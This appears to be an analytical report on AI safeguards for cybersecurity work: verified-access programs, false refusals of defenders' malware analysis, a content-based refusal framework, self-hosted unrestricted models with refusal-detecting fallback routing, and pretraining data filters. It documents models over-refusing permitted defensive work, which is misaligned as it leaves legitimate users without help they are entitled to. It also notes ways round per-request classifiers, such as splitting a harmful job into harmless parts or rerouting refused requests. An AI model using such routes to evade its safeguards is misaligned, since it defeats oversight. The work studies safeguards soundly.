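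OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product line called Daybreak. When OpenAI introduced two tiers in August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI recommends one tier, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. The other, Daybreak Red, gives approved organizations access to models with special training in security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 organizations and workspaces were using the program by September.

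The table compares the two tiers that best fit an analyst's work, using the terms in Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organizations, governments, and adults on an eligible paid plan |
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, detection engineering, checking vulnerabilities | Much the same, plus code review and testing patches |
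| Models with fewer blocks | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Target waiting time | Two days | None published |
| Identity check for individuals | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity verification and a physical security key |
| Data retention | Required, with a few exceptions | Approval does not include zero retention, which needs a separate arrangement |
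| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Not allowed, though a partner program exists |

The standard safeguards still apply to Blue users on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models. An approved analyst therefore has to choose between the best model and an older one that refuses less. Anthropic's Defense Access does include its newest model, Mythos 5.2.

The limits on client work matter because security firms write many threat reports for their customers. An approved firm can apply to use the model on customers' behalf if the firm's own staff review everything the customer receives, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. In an October version of the help page, Anthropic says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could exclude some threat intelligence firms.

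According to the same version, malware analysis "may be interrupted" for users outside the program, yet Anthropic's published categories of use list malware reverse engineering as benign. If those interruptions are errors, analysts have to verify their identity to do work that the policy already allows everyone to do.

Data retention is a problem for people who handle victims' logs or reports shared in confidence. Anthropic keeps the data to look for misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a planned alternative that combines zero retention with automated monitoring, but it is not yet generally available. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that a contractor, Persona, holds the identity documents and that Anthropic does not train models on them.

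Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to the user. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its own checks and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Does approval reduce refusals?

The clearest evidence from an analyst's point of view is a single before-and-after case in AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on application security. The newsletter's writer asked Claude Code to explain an installation script from a worm that steals developers' login tokens, and a classifier blocked the question. The writer applied to Anthropic's program at noon, received approval at 3:27 p.m., and sent the same question again. This time Claude explained which secrets the worm collects, how it sends them out and how it stays on the machine.

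The case is relevant because the task is ordinary threat intelligence. But the author reports only one attempt before approval and one after, so chance could have played a part. The program was also new and had few members, so three and a half hours may not be typical.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to one request changes with the user's access. The request was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Users without approval got a warning, or a refusal with an offer to write detection rules instead. For approved users, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber did. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate its intended policy more than its error rate. They do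 suggest that the policy permits writing detection rules even for unverified users.

Approval helps only if the company can lift the safeguard causing the refusal. In OpenAI's August test of advanced exploit requests, Blue access barely helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly everything. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive, completed only 57.3%. Analysts who read malware probably gain more from Blue access, since classifiers seem to cause most refusals of easier work.

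Both companies warn that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. Neither publishes false refusal rates before and after approval, although both should have the data to calculate them.

### A developer who would not apply

In *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a ./techtipsy blog post from November 19, 2026, a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting several business days for approval, to the data retention terms and to handing over an ID, with no certainty of being accepted. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on servers in the EU, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

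Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the post describes one person's experience and does not name the Claude model. The post had received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which shows that many readers sympathized but is not a measure of how often such blocks happen.

The block was probably a false positive, because Anthropic's October help page lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own code and patching known issues as work anyone can do. This is less clear if Claude had started building an exploit to confirm the flaw, since Anthropic reserves that for verified users.

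Cornelißen advises developers to state plainly that a project is their own and that the work is defensive. That may help, but students at the cyber defense competition who mentioned their authorization got more refusals. A classifier cannot check who owns a project. Verification establishes who the user is, but not whether a particular file or server belongs to them.

Anthropic is also trying a way to help defenders without giving them direct access to its strongest model. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a model is less risky when users can receive only a specific product, such as a patch or an alert. Security companies can build Mythos into tools that work this way. Such a tool could turn a threat report into a detection rule, with no way to ask for an exploit. However, the analyst could no longer ask follow-up questions,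 and Anthropic gives no figures on how often safeguards cause such tools to fail.

### Judging the content of a request

Better rules can make fuller use of the information already in a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each request on five dimensions and using the scores to decide whether to refuse. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the work.

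Content-based rules ignore what users say about their purpose, because attackers can lie. One example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it followed an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the introduction was removed. The models had apparently reacted to the introduction rather than to the danger in the task itself.

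This argument gives more reason to distrust claims of good intent than admissions of bad intent. Attackers have a reason to claim permission they lack, but defenders have little reason to say they are committing a crime. A developer could therefore ignore reassuring claims and still refuse when a user admits to an attack, as Anthropic does in every tier of its program.

Safeguards that ignore intent should still block some requests. Jones and colleagues found that six of eight leading models never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. Models can be too strict with one kind of security request and too lenient with another, so loosening all the safeguards together would fix the excessive strictness but not the leniency.

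To develop the dimensions, security experts wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious requests and scored them. They then looked for pairs that had the same scores but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the dimensions until they found no more obvious pairs. Each final dimension has four or five levels, which Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* simplifies to low, moderate and high.

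ATT&CK labels would not have been enough. Linder and colleagues compare two requests that have the same label, both for a way to make a program start automatically. The Windows request is common and easy to fulfill, while the request for a Cisco network device is unusual and takes expert skill, and intruders are harder to detect on that device.

### One technique, two requests

The Medusa advisory has a passage on deleting Windows' backup copies. An analyst could give a model this passage and ask for a rule that detects the deletion, while someone else could use the same passage to ask for a script that deletes the copies across a whole network. The last two columns below are estimates based on the paper's definitions, not scores from Irregular's experts.

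| Dimension | What it measures | Detection rule | Deletion script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were an attacker | Low or medium | Medium or high |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Apprentice | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve the user's defenses | Significant | Moderate |
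| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The detection rule's contribution is not zero, since an attacker could study the rule and change the commands to avoid it. Its risk score is harder to settle because the paper uses "risk" in two ways. In one place it defines risk as the harm expected from answering, which is low because the advisory already contains the commands. Elsewhere it treats risk as the harm of the completed attack, which is at least medium for ransomware.

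That difference could decide whether the request is allowed. The paper offers three sample policies, and the strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would allow the detection rule at low risk and refuse it at medium risk, however little the rule would help an attacker. The researchers expect this policy to block too much. The other two policies use all five dimensions. Even at medium risk, both would allow a request that had a larger contribution than the detection rule but the same scores otherwise.

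The deletion script would fare worse. One published example request has the same scores as the script at medium risk, except that it takes somewhat more expertise, and only the most permissive policy allows that request. The scores therefore separate the analyst from the possible attacker by what each wants the model to produce, without any evidence about who they are.

This method of writing policies has not yet been tested as a safeguard. Linder and colleagues did not build a classifier or measure how often their policies would wrongly refuse real requests. They report that the experts disagreed only slightly about contribution, but the experts also disagreed about how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store passwords. The researchers also call the frequency scores highly subjective and recommend using real traffic data instead.

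A developer would have to pay experts to score many requests, then train a classifier to imitate their scores, and the classifier would add its own errors. The framework also judges each request separately, so an attacker could split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. Still, clearer written rules can help a lot, as they did with Anthropic's biology classifier.

### Keeping the decision in-house

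In August 2026, David Bianco of Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, argued that defenders should not let AI providers decide which security tasks a model may perform. He calls the work lost to refusals a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by using unrestricted models. He proposes "operational sovereignty", in which a security team controls the safeguards on its own AI and has another model ready if the first one refuses.

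An organization knows things that a provider usually can't check, such as which analysts it employs, which systems it owns and whether it is investigating an attack. Running its own model lets it act on that knowledge. Bianco describes four ways to do this.

| Option | How it works | Main benefit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | The team runs a model on its own hardware or a private cloud | Full control over the model and its safeguards | Expensive chips that can take months to obtain, and specialist staff |
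| Model-as-a-service | A hosting company runs a model that the team chooses | No hardware to manage | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared servers may bring back the filters |
| Hybrid fallback | Software detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model without restrictions | The team keeps a leading model for most work | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret a request differently |
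| Collective inference | Organizations in one industry pay for a shared model | Members set the rules together | They have to agree on those rules, and an industry-wide attack could overload the system |

The hybrid option is the most practical for a team that is usually happy with its current model, but it depends on detecting refusals. Error messages from a classifier are easy to catch. Refusals in the model's own words are harder to catch, as the phrase search in the competition study showed.

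Bianco gives no refusal rates but recommends that organizations start by measuring their own. This is sensible whichever remedy they choose. A team that finds few refusals may not need its own model, and published results from several teams would help fill the largest gap in the evidence.

The evidence for self-hosting is mainly individual cases, such as the Hugging Face investigation. Bianco acknowledges that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting models is its business. He also believes that open-weight models have nearly caught up in reasoning, but offers no measurements. A somewhat weaker model may be good enough for reading a threat report.

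A model that never refuses also helps attackers, and the open-weight models in CyberDualEval almost never refused. Bianco replies that attackers already have such models, and that state-backed groups moved to them after providers banned their accounts. This is a good defense of a security team that downloads a published model, because the download gives attackers nothing new, but a weaker defense of the company that publishes the next, more capable model.

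An industry group that built a shared, unrestricted model for its members would again have to verify who its users are. It would need to keep criminals from joining or stealing an account, and would probably end up with checks much like Anthropic's. Any team that runs its own model also loses the provider's protections against an AI agent causing harm by mistake, unless it builds replacements.

### What a pretraining filter could borrow

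A pretraining filter could check a document's publisher, since it has no user to verify. A developer could keep everything from government security agencies and established security firms, identifying them by the web addresses it usually already has. That would keep the Medusa advisory in the training data with little extra work. It would not protect reports by independent researchers or copies of reports on unfamiliar sites, and it would let through any working exploit that a trusted publisher had printed.

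The Irregular framework is more promising because a filter can judge content. Its criteria of risk and technical complexity apply to documents almost as well as to requests. Defensive benefit and frequency are harder to apply, because the developer would have to estimate how much a document would help all the defenders who later use the model.

Contribution is the hardest to transfer. The detection rule and the deletion script get different scores because they are different outputs, but both draw on the same passage, which the filter has to keep or remove before anyone asks for either. The filter could remove only the commands and keep the description, but a model needs to know what such commands look like to write a good detection rule.

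Filtering pretraining data would make verified access and self-hosting less useful to defenders. Verified access can lift a classifier, and a self-hosted model may answer every question, but neither can supply knowledge that the developer removed before training. The developer could train a separate version on the removed documents for verified users, at extra cost. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argues that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough by itself, because cybersecurity touches almost every field.

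## Pretraining filters and their known errors

A pretraining filter has to judge far more text than a safeguard that reads requests. A single training set can hold more than 400 million documents, and running a large model over all of them would cost too much. Developers who filter for hazardous content can keep the cost down by working in stages:

1. They decide what counts as hazardous and collect labeled examples of hazardous and benign text.
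2. A program searches every document for words typical of the hazardous examples. Documents without such words go straight into the training data.
3. A classifier reads the documents that the search flagged and gives each one a score.
4. The developers choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it.
5. They train the model on the rest, usually with extra text to replace what they removed.

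As with Fable 5's classifiers, both stages have to flag a document before the filter removes it.

### A word list with no second stage

The simplest filter removes every document that contains a listed word. C4, a well-studied collection of web pages from April 2019, excludes every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

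*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), which held 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that stayed. Long pages, including long threat reports, have more chances to contain a listed word.

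The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. Some pages in those groups may still have been offensive, and the study doesn't include the share of all medical or legal pages that the list removed. But it shows that a list aimed at one subject can also remove pages about several others.

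The list also removed 42% of pages that a model classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as what the researchers call White-aligned English. The overall removal rate of 8% is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular kind of writing was lost. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all.

### Adding a classifier

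O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data with a word search followed by a classifier, and their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, describes both in unusual detail. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads such a model can undo its refusal training.

The labels came from WMDP, a benchmark for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The biology part includes 24,453 research papers labeled hazardous and 66,360 on general biology. The papers labeled hazardous cover subjects such as dual-use virology and are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous text.

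To make the word list, the researchers had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then kept 6,178 that were common enough in those papers relative to general biology. Some are still broad, such as "bioinformatics", which names a whole research field. Any document with at least two of the terms went to the classifier, including 8.42% of web pages in the main training stage.

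O'Brien and colleagues tested the word list on labeled documents and found 98% recall and 58% precision. Given the size of the test set, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 53%. Most of the benign test documents were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them, so the list flagged about half of the benign text closest to its target.

The list's precision on ordinary web pages was much lower. The researchers had a language model label about 75,000 pages that the list had flagged, and it judged only 11% of them hazardous. That figure is a good estimate of precision only if those pages were typical and the labels were right. Even so, the list flagged only about 7.5% of all benign web pages, compared with 53% of the benign biology texts.

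The classifier was meant to rescue these documents. It was a small language model, ModernBERT, trained on 198,184 examples. The researchers describe how they built it without giving its precision or recall, and they did not measure either filter stage's accuracy on the real training data. They do report how much the classifier removed from the data for the last phase of training, 89 million documents with a larger share of scientific text.

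| Filter | Share of documents removed | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word list only | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

For their main experiments, the researchers chose the threshold of 0.0105, which removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. About 2.6 million of the removed documents, nearly 60%, scored between this threshold and the higher one, meaning the classifier rated them as probably benign. The researchers say they chose to over-filter.

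Document length also affected removal, because the classifier split documents that were too long for it into chunks and removed the whole document if any one chunk scored above the threshold. A security filter built the same way could remove an entire advisory because of one page of commands.

### A canceled basketball tournament

O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that had failed both filter stages. One was a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another was a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The researchers acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

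Another removed document came from a programming question-and-answer forum. Someone had asked how to obfuscate a .NET program so that competitors could not easily reverse engineer it. Nothing in the question or the answer is about biology. The researchers had included WMDP's hacking texts among the benign examples to teach the classifier to leave such material alone. They don't explain why the classifier failed here, but they suspect that most of the documents it removed from that forum were mistakes.

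### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them on the biology questions from WMDP. In one version, the model sees four possible answers, and the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other version, the model doesn't see the choices, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both.

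| Filtering | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering removed about 40% to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing when the answer choices were shown, and nearly all of it when they were not. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous papers, more than ten times as many as models with the other safeguards the researchers tested.

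The first two filters in the table protected about equally well, although the word list alone removed many more documents. The model therefore seems to have learned little that was hazardous from the extra documents, as one would expect if most of them were benign. The researchers also released models filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of web pages in the main stage, but left those models out of their results. Those models could show how much of the safety margin was necessary.

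The small changes in general knowledge are only partly reassuring. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model could lose most of one subject with little effect on its average. The researchers tested benign biology with high school and college questions, and they report only minor effects on general capabilities. But they excluded virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous questions, so the test left out the benign knowledge most at risk.

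For the mixed filter in the last row, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same and may have protected the model's knowledge of benign biology. A model might lose more of that knowledge if a developer removed documents without replacing them.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

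Anthropic described a similar experiment in the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six ways of scoring documents and chose a single stage, in which a small language model trained on harmful and harmless examples scores every document.

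The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing the six methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. A version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The small model had an F1 of 0.94, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules on what to flag, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data.

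A high F1 on such a test does not guarantee high precision on the web, where harmful pages are much rarer. If only one web page in a thousand were harmful, a classifier with 94% precision and recall on an evenly balanced test would be wrong about more than 98% of the pages it flagged. Anthropic could avoid many of these errors with a stricter threshold. The researchers found that the flagged samples they read were harmful, but they don't say how many they read.

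The experiment shows that the synthetic test could be misleading. The researchers tried a second stage in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best scorer on that test, checked what the small model had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest this happened because real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who tested a security filter on a chatbot's answers about hacking could make the same mistake, since those answers would not look much like a government advisory.

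At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly. When Chen and colleagues set the filter too aggressively, natural science scores fell the most, so the damage was again greatest in the benign subject closest to the filter's target.

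Anthropic does not publish the share of documents that the filter removed, or the filter's precision and recall separately. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how many harmless chemistry or biology papers the filter removed.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard the good and bad parts of each one together. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology.

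They tested two methods, loss masking and removal. A language model learns by predicting each next token and adjusting itself when it is wrong. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not adjust itself based on its predictions of them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

To get labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They extended the label to neighboring tokens with a weaker signal to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the data. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like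 "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

After token removal, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as ordinary models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. On multiple-choice tests, biology scores fell slightly and scores in other subjects did not change.

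The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.94 compared with 0.89), but it judged whole documents, while the token classifier judged individual tokens. If a page about farming contains two sentences about a disease, even a perfect document classifier must either keep those sentences or remove the whole page.

Token filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. The best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers deliberately flipped some of its decisions, filtering quickly became less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but this made the models worse at other subjects too.

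The filtering method can also affect false refusals. In one experiment, models pretrained on filtered data were then trained to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on data with individual tokens removed refused twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

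Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. That works if the aim is to refuse a whole subject. But filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects the filter had removed. A model that had seen little security text might also struggle to tell a request for a detection rule from a request for an attack, and refuse both.

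### Commands inside a narrative

Token filtering seems ideal for a threat report with a few command lines among pages of explanation. If a developer trained a classifier to flag only commands that an attacker could reuse, and applied it to the Medusa advisory, each method would leave the model with something different.

| What the model gets from the advisory | Document filtering | Token removal | Loss masking |
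|---|---|---|---|
| The account of how the group works | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The commands, as text to read | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Practice at writing the commands | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Loss masking looks like the best option for analysts. The model could learn what an attack command looks like in context, which may help it explain a log, but it would get less practice writing detection rules that contain the command. Nobody has tested this with threat reports.

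The benefit depends on the filter having a narrow target. Rathi and Radford removed all medical content, not just medical knowledge that could hurt someone. An equally broad filter for hacking would flag most of the narrative as well. Their method also extends labels to neighboring words, which could spread a flag from a command to the sentence that explains it. They acknowledge that dual-use information is hard to filter correctly.

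A narrow target is also a problem because many commands have innocent uses. In the advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hackers, a classifier that distinguished malicious from innocent uses would hide the Guest Shell commands where the intruders use them but keep them where the agencies recommend them. The model would still learn the commands unless the developer also removed the defensive advice.

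### Has anyone filtered cybersecurity text?

No AI developer appears to have publicly reported filtering cybersecurity text from its pretraining data. The filters that developers have described cover other subjects. When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, it reused GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, with a focus on "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This is milder than removing the subject, since the model still sees a sample.

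Anthropic mentions data cleaning and filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in general terms. It came closer to reporting a cybersecurity filter when it released Claude Opus 4.7, saying in a statement quoted by ITPro that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. It did not name the method, which could have been filtering the pretraining data or changing the later stages of training.

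This silence is weak evidence about what companies do, because a company could be filtering security text without saying so. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how much.

At least one study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), has tested removing cybersecurity text from training data, along with text on virology, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. The researchers trained separate models without some of these four subjects and measured how well each model predicted text from the missing ones. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subjects more as the models grew, with little effect on the subjects that were kept.

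The researchers' security text was about 40 million tokens of arXiv papers, which they selected by category. Because they didn't need a classifier, the experiment gives no false positive rate. The papers are also very different from incident reports, and the general web text probably still contained plenty about security. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is different from testing whether the models could write a detection rule.

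Their main goal was to find a cheaper substitute for filtering. They gave the model a separate module for each subject, which learned mostly from that subject's texts. After training, they could switch a module off, and the model then behaved much like one that had never seen those texts. A developer could leave the security module on for verified analysts and turn it off for everyone else, without training two models. The method also worked much better than filtering when only some of the texts were labeled, as would usually be the case for security writing scattered across the web.

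Most other experiments are about biology. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The known error rates of pretraining filters therefore come from biology, medicine and the offensive words in C4. Anyone applying them to threat intelligence has to allow for how those subjects differ from cybersecurity.

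### Why cybersecurity may behave differently

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data. Much of dual-use virology fits that description, but hacking skill fits it less well, because a model that can read and write code can often find security flaws in code. Anthropic says any hacking skill Claude Sonnet 5 has probably comes from its general abilities, not from targeted training.

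Claude Opus 5 is a stronger example. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately left out training focused on cybersecurity, but the model's cybersecurity skill still rose as its general ability improved. It found flaws in 79.4% of one set of tests, close to Mythos 5's 80%. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working exploits, succeeding in 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as intended. However, Anthropic left out practice at offensive tasks, not texts about security, so the result does not show what a pretraining filter would do.

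If general coding ability supplies much of the offensive skill, a filter could hurt defenders more than attackers. A model learns precise facts useful to defenders, such as which group uses which tools or how an intrusion unfolded, from a limited number of reports. A filter could remove those facts and leave the model nearly as good at finding new flaws. But some offensive knowledge is also precise, such as the steps for exploiting one particular product, and a filter might remove that effectively.

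Benign text is also closer to the filter's target in cybersecurity than in biology. Developers can check a biology filter against high school questions, which are far from weapons material. A similar check with basic computer security questions would probably be just as reassuring, but it would not test threat reports, which resemble the hazardous material much more closely. In biology, the word list flagged benign texts near its target about seven times as often as it flagged ordinary web pages.

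Finally, a filter does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and their filtered models did well when they could see the relevant abstract. A filtered model should therefore still be able to use an advisory that an attacker or analyst pastes in. But the researchers designed the questions so that anyone with the abstract could answer them, so the results are little evidence about harder work that depends on background from other reports.

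## Estimating how much threat intelligence a filter would remove

Nobody appears to have published results from running a pretraining filter on threat intelligence. Any estimate of how much such a filter would remove therefore has to rely on error rates from safeguards that judge requests, or from filters for other subjects.

### The cases side by side

*Trident* (2026) adds a measurement on technical text about malware. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 1,000 behavior reports, which record what a program did on an isolated test machine. Gemini had to identify the half that described malicious programs. Gemini caught 96.2% of them, or 96.8% if its failures to answer count as malware verdicts. The researchers inspected those failures and found "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" errors, which means Google's safeguards had blocked the material. The difference of 0.6 percentage points comes to 3 blocked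 reports out of 500.

| Case | What the safeguard judged | What set off the block | Harmless items blocked | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student competition | A request | Unclear, though rates were higher with attack words and for some tasks | 12.2% overall, 34.3% for malware analysis, none for log analysis | Rephrase, or try another model |
| CyberDualEval | A request with vulnerable code | Mostly the providers' filters | 1% of explanations for GPT-6 Astra, 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 | Try another model |
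| NotInject | A sentence | Words typical of prompt injections | 0.3% to 99.1%, depending on the detector | Retrain or replace the detector |
| Fable 5 at launch | A session | Classifiers for several subjects | Under 5% of all sessions, correct blocks included | Edit and retry, or use the fallback |
| Fable 5, academic questions | A multiple-choice question | Biology, chemistry and medicine | 0 of 15 on computer security, 43 of 120 overall | Ask another model |
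| Hugging Face | Requests containing attack logs | Attack commands and payloads | Unknown | The team switched to GLM-5.2 |
| *Trident* | A request with a malware behavior report | Unknown | 3 of 500 | Try another model |
| Biology word list | A document | Two or more listed terms | About 7.5% of web pages, 53% of biology test texts | Train the model again |
| Anthropic's weapons filter | A document | A classifier score above the threshold | Unpublished | Train the model again |

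Some of these figures can't be used to make an estimate. The 5% figure is a share of sessions, which can't be converted into a rate for documents, and the Hugging Face case doesn't provide a rate.

The last column matters as much as the rates. According to an Anthropic help page, a conversation that has fallen back to Opus stays there until the user switches back to Fable. The safeguards may then block it again if the flagged message is still in the conversation, though editing the message often helps. An analyst loses some time this way, whereas a filtering mistake lasts as long as the model does. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites evidence that filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo than other safeguards. Developers want that durability against attackers who try to restore dangerous knowledge, but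 it presumably also applies to knowledge removed by mistake.

### One word list, three error rates

The biology word list had a false positive rate of about 53% on biology texts and 7.5% on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues also tested it on the biology texts combined with additional web pages, and their results imply a rate of 69%. The additional pages all came from documents that the list had already flagged, so every benign one was necessarily a false positive.

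A false positive rate therefore depends on both the filter and the test collection. The 12.2% from the competition is an average over the questions the students asked, and more malware questions would probably have raised it. A filter's rate on threat intelligence would likewise depend on the mix of news-like accounts and lists of commands in the documents.

A filter's mistakes tend to be concentrated in the harmless text most similar to its target, as they were with both the biology word list and Anthropic's weapons filter. This pattern is safer to carry over to threat intelligence than the numbers themselves.

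### Why a filter might make more mistakes

A filter has to use little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used at most 0.83% as much as the training run, and Chen and colleagues scored documents with a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. A classifier has to work out who is acting in a passage to tell an intruder's `guestshell destroy` from an administrator's, and a small one may fail at that. A bigger model won't necessarily do better, since adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second stage made Anthropic's weapons filter worse.

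A filter also works without a user request, which is often the best evidence that a task is harmless. Developers may set its threshold for high recall, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and leave it there. Fable 5 also started with a wide safety margin, but Anthropic knew it was frustrating legitimate users and narrowed it for biology within two months. Users don't notice a filter's mistakes, so its developer has less reason to revisit it.

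Much security vocabulary is general, which would be another problem for a word list. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) used 795 keywords to find security content in training prompts. They include "authentication" and "encryption", which appear throughout ordinary software documentation. The researchers excluded 17 others that matched too much unrelated text. They were only looking for security content, which is easier to find than dangerous content. A similar list would send nearly every English threat report to the second stage, so the amount removed would depend almost entirely on the classifier. Reports in other languages would mostly pass without reaching the classifier, as would any foreign-language guides to hacking.

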